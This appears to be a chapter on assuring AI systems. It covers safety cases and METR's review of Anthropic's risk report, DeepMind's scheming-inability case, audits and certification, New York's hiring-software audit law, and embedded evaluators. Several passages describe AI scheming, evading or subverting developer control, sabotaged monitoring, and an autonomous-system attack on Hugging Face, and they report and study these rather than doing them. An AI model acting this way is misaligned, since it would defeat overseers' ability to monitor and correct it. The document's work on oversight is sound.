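Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers four kinds of catastrophic risk. One is that AI could automate research and development, which might speed up technical progress dangerously. Anthropic claimed that the risk of such a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, or from any weaker Anthropic model was very low. The nonprofit evaluator METR examined the argument, and the table summarises some of METR's main objections.

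| Step in the argument | Anthropic's support | METR's objection |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot replace an entry-level AI researcher | Mainly a survey of 16 staff | The answers did not distinguish a tiny chance from one of nearly 50% |
| The risk is therefore low in AI research | The model cannot fully automate the work | A model that ran all the experiments under human direction could still speed up progress greatly |
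| The risk is therefore low in other fields too | AI research is the field Anthropic knows best, and serves as an early sign | Anthropic needed evidence that automation would not become dangerous earlier in another field, such as biology |

Anthropic relied on the survey because the model had reached the top of the scale on most of the automated tests. The key question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could take over an entry-level researcher's job. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40%, which is not a very low risk, would all have chosen that answer.

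Five of the 16 at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model. It then stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but warned that following up on only the worrying answers could bias the result. The survey's title and wording could also have encouraged reassuring answers, since one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

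METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. An assurance case can thus reach a true conclusion by an inadequate argument, which a reviewer who checked only the conclusion would miss. METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option such as "less than 1%". Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but did not.

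In another report, published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of AI progress, the point at which it thinks self-improving AI may start to become a problem, but that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. The report also disclosed a failure in the protections against biological weapons, which the February report had said included filters that block dangerous answers in real time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters had not run on the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, and about 50,000 people had access to models through those platforms. Even a simple defeater, such as "the filters are not running everywhere", could have led someone to check where they were running.

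### An inability argument and its counter-cases

Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro is closer to the traditional form. DeepMind claims that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing an objective its developers did not intend. It argues that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and it used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

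This structure helps because only one of the two inabilities has to be real. To use invented figures, if DeepMind were 80% sure of each inability and the doubts were independent, it could be 96% sure of at least one. But the whole case depends on the premise that severe harm requires both abilities.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review in which six people spent about four person-months on the case, using Assurance 2.0. It uses two accidents to challenge the premise that great damage requires stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, one change passed ordinary checks and did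 the damage without any stealth.

The CrowdStrike example is stronger because Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both accidents show that ordinary oversight can miss a single very harmful change, a possibility DeepMind had largely ruled out in its argument. Neither involved scheming, so they don't show how much stealth a scheming model would need.

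The reviewers found that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack them in real use. They also wrote three counter-cases, which challenged the reliance on tests, the reliance on human oversight, and the reliance on evidence about the product without evidence about the organisation. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on release or meant it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a release decision.

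### What the AI cases leave out

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but little of the practice behind it. In older industries, work on the case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. Engineers keep a log of hazards, try to remove each one, reduce those they cannot remove, and name someone responsible for the remaining risk. Many AI safety cases are instead written to show that a finished model is safe to release because tests have found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also test engines against bird strikes, but their safety argument relies on design decisions made long before the test as well.

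Feakins and colleagues also criticise the focus on catastrophes, which some authors define as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. An analysis with this focus may leave out a fault that does less damage at first but could later cause a catastrophe. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a document only confirms what its writers already believed. Anthropic's February report avoids some of these problems because it covers models used only inside the company, it describes protections as well as tests, and Anthropic planned a new report every three to six months.

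The traditional practice also must change to fit AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, that there may be no correct answers to test against, and that a supplier can change the model in ways the system owner doesn't control. The paper offers reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence, with patterns for problems such as model updates, and applies them to an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts.

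One of their patterns deals with missing answers by comparing the AI system with whatever it replaces. For example, an employer might argue that its ranking system is no worse than its recruiters were. If the recruiters' impact ratio was 0.70 and the system's is 0.73 (invented figures), the system does better than the recruiters but still falls below the four-fifths threshold. Anyone making a comparative argument therefore also has to show that the old practice was acceptable.

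### Arguing for an ethical conclusion

The employer's case started from requirements that somebody had already chosen. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) offers a template for arguing that a system's use is ethically acceptable overall. The test is whether the people affected "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it", so an objection counts only if there is good reason for it.

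Three parts of the argument cover benefit, avoidance of unjustified harm, and respect for human autonomy, meaning people's ability to live by their own reasons. Their tables show, respectively, who gains, who bears the remaining risk, and whose choices the system limits. A fourth part, on justice, combines the three tables to assess whether the benefits, risks and limits on choice are fairly distributed. Transparency provides the information all four parts need. For the ranking system, the combined table might begin like this (the entries are invented).

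| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk | Limit on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Lower hiring costs | Fines and missed candidates | None |
| Recruiters | Fewer CVs to read | Blame for errors they could not see | They choose mostly from the software's list |
| Applicants with career breaks | None | Lower ranks unrelated to ability | They cannot opt out |

The last row fails the first justice check, that no group may bear only risk. In response, the employer might let these applicants ask for a person to read their CVs. The second check is that the system must not entrench existing inequalities. Finally, specialists and the people affected, or representatives they trust, discuss the distribution and adjust it until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise. Porter and colleagues recommend that an independent person, such as an ethicist, take part to keep the most powerful group from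 dominating.

Critics of ethical principles for AI call them meaningless, because nobody defines the contested terms, and toothless, because nobody enforces them. The template partly addresses the first complaint by defining its terms and including trade-offs in the argument, but it cannot enforce anything. Porter and colleagues illustrate it only with an imagined robotaxi service, and they acknowledge that there is no settled way to measure many of the harms and benefits.

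An ethical conclusion can therefore take the same form as a safety claim, and critics can challenge it with defeaters in the same way. The two also overlap in content, because calling a system "acceptably safe" involves a value judgement that testing cannot settle. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby report a judgement that deaths caused by self-driving cars are 100 times less tolerable than deaths caused by human drivers.

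People may disagree about whether it is unfair to prefer applicants without career breaks. Evidence can show how many people lose a place because of that preference, but not whether they have good reason to object. The argument is only as strong as the principles and discussion behind it. Someone who rejects those principles can reject the conclusion without disputing any of the evidence.

### Who may accept the remaining risk

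In safety engineering, a risk owner decides whether to accept a remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. British practice requires the risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner may stop when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A hiring manager who applied this principle would weigh the employer's money against other people's chances of getting a job.

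Bloomfield and Rushby treat the question of which risks are tolerable as social and political, because the answer depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. In Britain, a public inquiry into nuclear safety led the safety regulator to publish how it decides which risks are tolerable. DeepMind has written that society should decide which harms count as severe. Its reviewers replied that, until society agrees, a developer has to state which harms its case covers.

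In the hiring example, the manager can accept a risk that falls on the employer, such as slower recruitment, but has much weaker standing to accept one on behalf of applicants, who had no part in the decision and may need the job too much to withdraw. Porter and colleagues suggest that a trusted regulator could consent for people who cannot practically be asked. Unlawful discrimination remains unlawful even if a manager accepts the risk.

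### Do assurance cases reduce harm?

There is little direct evidence that safety cases work. Leveson observed in 2011 that most papers on them offered opinions or advice on writing them, without data on whether they worked. Feakins and colleagues note that two influential papers on AI safety cases justify the method by its use in other industries. Wide use shows that regulators and companies find safety cases workable, but it is weaker evidence of their effectiveness than a fall in accidents would be.

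Offshore oil provides the most encouraging evidence for safety cases. An explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and the public inquiry led Britain to require safety cases for offshore installations. No British platform has had a disaster on that scale since. But responsibility for offshore safety also passed to a different regulator, and companies had just seen what an explosion could do, so nobody can attribute the improvement to safety cases alone. The good record of civil aircraft software doesn't show whether safety cases work either, because its developers mostly follow detailed standards instead of writing an explicit assurance case.

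There is better evidence that reviewing a case exposes mistakes. METR found the miscounted survey answer and expected Anthropic to correct it, and DeepMind's reviewers found a doubtful premise. Neither measured whether its review made anyone safer. Researchers could test part of the benefit by planting faults in the evidence about a hiring system. They would give some examiners an assurance case and others an ordinary report, then count how many faults each group found.

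## Having an independent party check

The employer and the vendor both want to use the ranking system, and they wrote its assurance case. METR's review of Anthropic's argument showed how an outsider can find faults that an assurance case's writers missed or tolerated. The value of an outsider's approval depends on what they checked, what they could see, and who chose and paid them.

### Audit, certification and inspection

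In an audit, someone independent of a system or organisation examines it against stated criteria. Auditors usually work from records and samples, and give an opinion about a period such as the past year. Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product or organisation meets a standard, so that buyers can rely on the result without studying the evidence. An inspection is a direct look at one thing or place at one time, such as a food inspector's visit to a kitchen. Inspectors often work for a regulator and may arrive unannounced.

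In the hiring example, an auditor might calculate last year's impact ratios from the employer's records. A certification body might confirm that the vendor's procedures for managing AI meet a standard. An inspector might sit beside the recruiter for a morning to see whether anyone opens a CV from outside the top 20. The vendor could keep its certificate even if the impact ratio was 0.73, because a standard for procedures may not set a minimum ratio.

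Auditors need specific criteria, because an auditor asked only whether the employer's hiring is "responsible" can defend almost any answer. They also need access to the evidence and the competence to understand it. An accountant, for example, can recalculate an impact ratio but may not notice that the vendor tested an older version of the model. Auditors also need independence from the party that pays them, since they may lose the client if they report bad news.

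### What security certificates have been worth

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The vendor writes a document that states what the product protects, against which threats and under which assumptions. A licensed laboratory, which the vendor normally chooses and pays, checks the product against that document at one of seven levels, and a national body issues the certificate. A higher level means the laboratory checked more thoroughly, but the vendor's claims may still be modest.

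Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a certificate at the fourth level in October 2002. The evaluation assumed a well-managed system whose users were not hostile, an environment that many buyers did not have. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread over the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP, and infected at least hundreds of thousands of computers.

Buyers can also misunderstand a label. In 2008 Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge showed that they could tap card details and PINs from two widely used British payment terminals, one of them with a bent paper clip. The payment industry had described the terminals as "evaluated" under Common Criteria, which did not mean that anyone had certified them, and the evaluation reports were secret.

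SOC 2 is an accounting firm's report on how a service company protects its customers' data. The company describes its controls, and the accountants give an opinion on them. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Every report must cover security, but the other four possible subjects, including privacy, are optional. An employer can learn from a vendor's clean SOC 2 report how the CV database is protected, but not whether the vendor's system discriminates. There is little public evidence on whether companies with clean reports suffer fewer breaches.

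The evidence is better for Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that certifies five basic controls, such as firewalls and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire, which a certification body reviews. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests its computers. The government reports that organisations with the five controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. In a laboratory study, researchers at Lancaster University found that the controls stopped or weakened attacks on nearly all of 200 known vulnerabilities, which may explain the difference.

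But organisations choose whether to apply, and careful ones are more likely to. Suppose that 1% of careful organisations and 10% of careless ones make a claim each year, and that the certificate itself changes nothing. If 95% of certified organisations are careful, but only 20% of the others are, the claim rates are:

certified: 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

uncertified: 0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 10% = 8.2%

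In this invented case, certified organisations make 82% fewer claims even though certification had no effect. An insurer can still use the certificate to identify careful customers. A government deciding whether to make certification compulsory needs to compare similar organisations with and without it.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case in which it accused Facebook of deceiving users about privacy. The order required the company to run a privacy programme and to have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC.

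Facebook learned in December 2015 that the developer of a personality quiz had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. PwC nevertheless concluded in its assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively enough to give reasonable assurance. The public learned the scale in 2018, when Facebook estimated that the data of up to 87 million people was involved.

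Megan Gray, a lawyer who studied these orders in 2018, pointed out that they required "assessments", which leave more room than audits for relying on managers' assertions. When the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for breaking the order, it also changed the terms. The assessor now has to gather and test evidence independently, and must not rely mainly on statements by management. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor. These changes gave the assessor more access and independence, although Facebook still pays for the assessments.

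### Boeing's employees as the regulator's representatives

The US Federal Aviation Administration has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. They understand the aircraft better than most outsiders could, but the manufacturer pays their salaries and decides their promotions.

By November 2016, the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated 79 of the Boeing 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to a 2020 report by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general. A committee of the House of Representatives investigated the aircraft after two crashes killed 346 people, and cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the authorised employees who answered the survey, 39% said they faced undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

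The committee also found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the aircraft's new flight-control software activated without a command. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the authorised employees knew about the test but did not tell the regulator.

Flying became very safe during the decades when delegation was in use, so delegation alone cannot explain the crashes. But it makes the regulator depend on employees to report problems that their employer would prefer to keep quiet. An AI vendor's internal test team is in a similar position, and usually has no duty to report to a regulator.

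### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). State rules required certain factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

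The researchers worked with the state regulator on 473 factories and randomly put about half of them under a new system with four changes.

1. The regulator's side assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Engineers revisited some of the factories without warning and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were accurate.

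Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. They evidently knew how to measure smoke, so incompetence cannot explain the old figures. The factories responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

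All four changes were made together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from payment and how much from the repeat measurements. A regulator of hiring software who copied only the central fund might get a smaller effect. Smoke also has a measurable concentration and a legal limit, whereas an auditor of the ranking system has more room for judgement, which makes it harder to catch a biased report by repeating the work.

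### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has tried compulsory audits of systems much like the invented one. City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that substantially assists or replaces human decisions about hiring and promotion. Since July 2023, the main duty of employers that use such software has been to have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios every year by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Their other main duties are to post a summary online and to tell applicants that software will assess them. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

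The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.73 and keep using the system without breaking this law, although federal discrimination law would still apply. The audit also doesn't cover age, disability or the reasons for a low ratio.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for employers' audit reports and notices to applicants in late 2023, as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 a notice. Among the 267 with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice.

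The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have decided that the law did not apply to them, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how they describe their decisions. Of 26 employers that replied to questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer should have posted one.

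Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.80, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that threshold. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. A lawyer might advise this because the report could help an applicant sue, while the penalty for not publishing is at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

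If employers publish selectively, readers can learn little from the reports about the tools in use. In an invented example, 100 employers commission audits and 40 get a ratio below 0.80. If the other 60 all publish but only two of the 40 do, 3% of the published reports show a low ratio, compared with 40% of all audits. Wright and colleagues stress that their data are consistent with selective publication but do not prove it.

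The city's rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because small samples give unreliable ratios. About 20% of the ratios were missing for this reason. But with 10,000 applications, auditors could leave out a group of 150 people. If the system shortlisted 15% of them and 30% of everyone else, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. A minimum number of people would be a better cut-off than a percentage.

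*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law and its rules also leave the auditor or a standards body to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent their software, so neither they nor their auditors can usually examine the vendor's model and training data. An auditor can still calculate the ratios from a table of results, but would have trouble finding out what caused them.

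Enforcement has been weak too. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) by DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers. The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the responsible department. That department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one breach. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches. One company may account for several of those, so the figures don't give a breach rate. DLA Piper adds that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations,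 including interviews and demonstrations of the software where appropriate.

New York's law requires an auditor with no financial stake in the employer, but the employer still chooses and pays that auditor, as factories did in Gujarat. The city could adopt more of the experiment's methods by assigning auditors at random and having a second auditor repeat some of the work. It would also need a register of the employers that use such software, or nobody would know which reports were missing.

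### How much the auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, distinguishes several kinds of access. The hiring examples are invented.

- With black-box access, auditors can submit inputs and read outputs. They could send in CVs and look at the ranks.
- With grey-box access, they also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities behind each answer. They could notice that a woman's CV came close to a lower score even when the final rank was the same.
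- With white-box access, they can examine and alter the whole model, including its weights. They could switch off the part that represents sex and see whether the ranks change.
- Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, such as training data, documentation, internal test results and staff. They could read the vendor's instructions to the model.

An auditor with white-box access can do everything that one with black-box access can, and more. Outside-the-box access is separate from both, and may be the most useful for the ranking system. If the vendor has instructed the model to rank applicants without career breaks higher, an auditor who can read the instruction will find this out quickly, while one who can only submit CVs has to suspect it first and then design a test for it.

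Developers have good reasons to limit access, since a competitor or a hostile government could use stolen weights. They can still let auditors work on company premises or run tests in a sealed computing environment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such an environment, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

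### Four levels of assurance

An audit of an AI company could mean three weeks of tests or three years of unrestricted access. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear. They designed the levels for developers of the most advanced models, and want auditors to examine the whole company. A developer may protect its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed on an internal server, where a thief could copy them and run the model without safeguards.

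| Level | Typical access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions of a system for weeks or a few months, with some internal documents | Most of what the company states | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access for months, with safety documents, decision records and staff interviews | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs and skilled fraud |
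| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models for years, with authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion between several parties, or compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, including of the hardware, with visits at short notice | Long-studied cryptographic methods have no unknown flaws | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

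PwC's assessment of Facebook would have drawn less criticism if everyone had read it as an AAL-1 result. At that level, auditors might report finding no evidence of a dangerous ability in three weeks of testing. At AAL-2, they might report that they repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if heavy investment began soon. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits several million dollars a year. They would require someone other than the audited company to pay only from AAL-3 upwards, although they want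 research on other ways of paying much sooner. An auditor whose fee does not depend on the result may still expect future work or continued access to depend on it.

Several of the writers work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would gain from more demand for them. The scheme is also untested at its upper levels. But an employer with a much smaller budget can use the question in the third column. If the vendor offers a bias audit, the employer can ask which of the vendor's statements the auditor checked and which it accepted without checking.

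### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators used to test an AI model shortly before its release, often with little more than black-box access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and much of the risk depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures. Apollo cites an incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The problem arose too early in development for tests of the finished model to have caught it.

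In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. Six METR staff have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

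OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a particular task.

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are examining whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, and plans a second assessment of its monitoring.
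- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work. By the definitions above, that role is closer to consulting than to auditing, because its main purpose is to help OpenAI improve its models.

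Critics say that OpenAI has not kept its promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

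Apollo's four months of access to training records, unreleased models and researchers come close to AAL-2 for the questions it is examining. Transluce's six weeks are closer to the length of an AAL-1 audit. METR's position at Anthropic appears to go further than either, but one team of six for a whole company is still far from the several long-term auditors of AAL-3.

### Who can redact, delay or end the work

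Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. At OpenAI, the assessors also publish their own findings, but the company can have confidential information removed and ask them to delay publication.

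Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and the records are unclear, Apollo cannot report it. But Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

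Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an evaluator's right to explain its own limits an essential part of the agreement. METR used a similar right in an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in 2026. The companies decided which confidential information METR could disclose, so its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) tells readers whether the removed information was important to its conclusions.

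A veto is more damaging than a redaction because readers may never learn that the report exists. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers part of Anthropic's August report and was written for METR under older terms that included a veto. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but published reviews cannot show how often a company has used a veto, just as New York's published audits cannot show how many employers withheld theirs.

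Under the newer terms, METR has already disagreed publicly with Anthropic. It reviewed Anthropic's judgement that AI had not yet doubled the pace of AI progress, using a private version of the company's August report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic could redact confidential details but did not stop METR from publishing this conclusion.

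How independent evaluators should be paid is still unsettled. Anthropic's criteria require that evaluators hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and admits that pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that takes no money may still depend on the company for the access it needs to do the evaluation.

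Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom US regulators place inside large banks. Those examiners work for the regulator, which has legal authority to see a bank's records, and the bank cannot remove them because it dislikes a finding. METR's staff, however, are at Anthropic by agreement. OpenAI's arrangements with Apollo and Transluce run for a fixed time, and any further work needs OpenAI's consent. Either company can replace an unwelcome assessor by choosing another for the next assessment, without ending the current one early.

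## Keeping an approval valid after release

Suppose an auditor examines the ranking system in January and finds nothing wrong. That finding applies to one version of the software, used by one employer's recruiters on the CVs people sent last year. By June, the software, the recruiters or the kind of CVs people send may have changed.

The AI developer can replace the language model. The vendor can edit the model's instructions, for example by asking for "energetic" candidates, which may put older applicants at a disadvantage. The employer can give the software to new users, such as shop managers who interview only the top five names. The job applications can also change while the software stays the same, which engineers call drift.

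Drift is easy to miss because it happens without anyone deciding to change the system. Many applicants now write their CVs with a language model. In a 2025 simulation of hiring for 24 occupations, Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang found that candidates whose CVs came from the same model that judged them were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own. A hiring system that passed its tests before this habit spread could now be unfair to people who write their own CVs, even though its code has not changed.

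### What survives a new model

When the AI developer replaces the model, the employer doesn't have to start again. Some of its evidence never depended on the model.

| Evidence | After the replacement | What the employer or vendor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' check of the requirements | Still valid | Nothing, unless the law or the jobs have changed |
| Proof that first names cannot affect the score | Valid if its assumptions still hold | Confirm that the vendor's code is unchanged and that the new model always gives the same text the same score |
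| 3,000 clean first-name tests | No longer valid | Repeat them |
| Last year's impact ratios | Describe the old model only | Run last year's applications through the new model |
| Practical test of randomly chosen applicants | The marks are valid, but the ranks are not | Compare the old marks with the new ranks |
| Records of successful challenges | Show the old model's errors | Check those cases again, and collect new ones over several months |
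| List of hazards | Mostly valid | Look for new abilities, such as reading text inside images |

Running last year's applications through the new model can reveal more than comparing yearly totals. In an invented example, the old model shortlisted 240 of 800 women and 300 of 1,000 men. The new model drops 70 of those women, adds 40 other women and gives the remaining 30 places to men. It therefore shortlists 210 women and 330 men, and the impact ratio falls from 1 to just under 0.80.

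The 240 and the 210 come from the same 800 women, so the employer can count how many women's results changed in each direction, but only if it kept each person's result as well as the totals. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt a woman, a split as uneven as 70 to 40 would happen less than once in 200 times. If the totals had come from two different groups of 800 women, a difference of 30 or more would arise by chance about one time in ten.

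The vendor can't predict from a rerun how recruiters will react to the new shortlists, or how applicants will adapt once they learn what the new model scores highly. It should therefore watch the first few months of live use more closely than usual.

### Approving changes in advance

Medical device makers have a similar problem with software that reads scans. In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, the FDA can approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. According to FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, a plan for AI software should have three parts.

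1. Description of modifications. The manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, such as retraining the software on images from a new make of scanner. The list should be short, and each change specific enough to test.
2. Modification protocol. The manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result against criteria set in advance, and deliver the update to users.
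3. Impact assessment. It weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The changes must keep the device within its intended use. A manufacturer with software approved to read adults' scans would generally have to apply again if it wanted the software to read children's scans too.

The employer could write a similar plan into its contract with the vendor. Under the plan, the vendor could move to a newer version of the same model only if that version passed the first-name test and, on last year's applications, kept the impact ratio above 0.80 for each kind of job with enough applicants.

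The first part of the plan is harder to write when a vendor rents its language model from an AI developer. A device maker that retrains its software on new scans knows what it changed and roughly what to expect. A new general-purpose model can differ from the old one in every kind of answer, and the developer may not say how it was made. The vendor therefore can't describe the change, although it can still specify the tests. It also can't keep using the old version if the developer withdraws it, so their contract needs a notice period long enough for testing.

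Repeated attempts weaken the tests. If an unfair model has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the vendor tries ten such models on the same CVs, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The employer could keep some of the CVs secret from the vendor and use them only for the final check.

### Reconstructing a decision

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight. Investigators found that four bolts were missing and that factory workers had opened the panel during a repair, but Boeing had no record of the work. The cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound, so it had recorded over the accident.

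An investigator needs records of what the system did and of why people built it that way. Kroll calls this traceability in a 2021 paper, and argues that it must connect the technical records to the purposes and decisions behind the system. If a woman challenges her rejection from March, the employer should be able to find the following:

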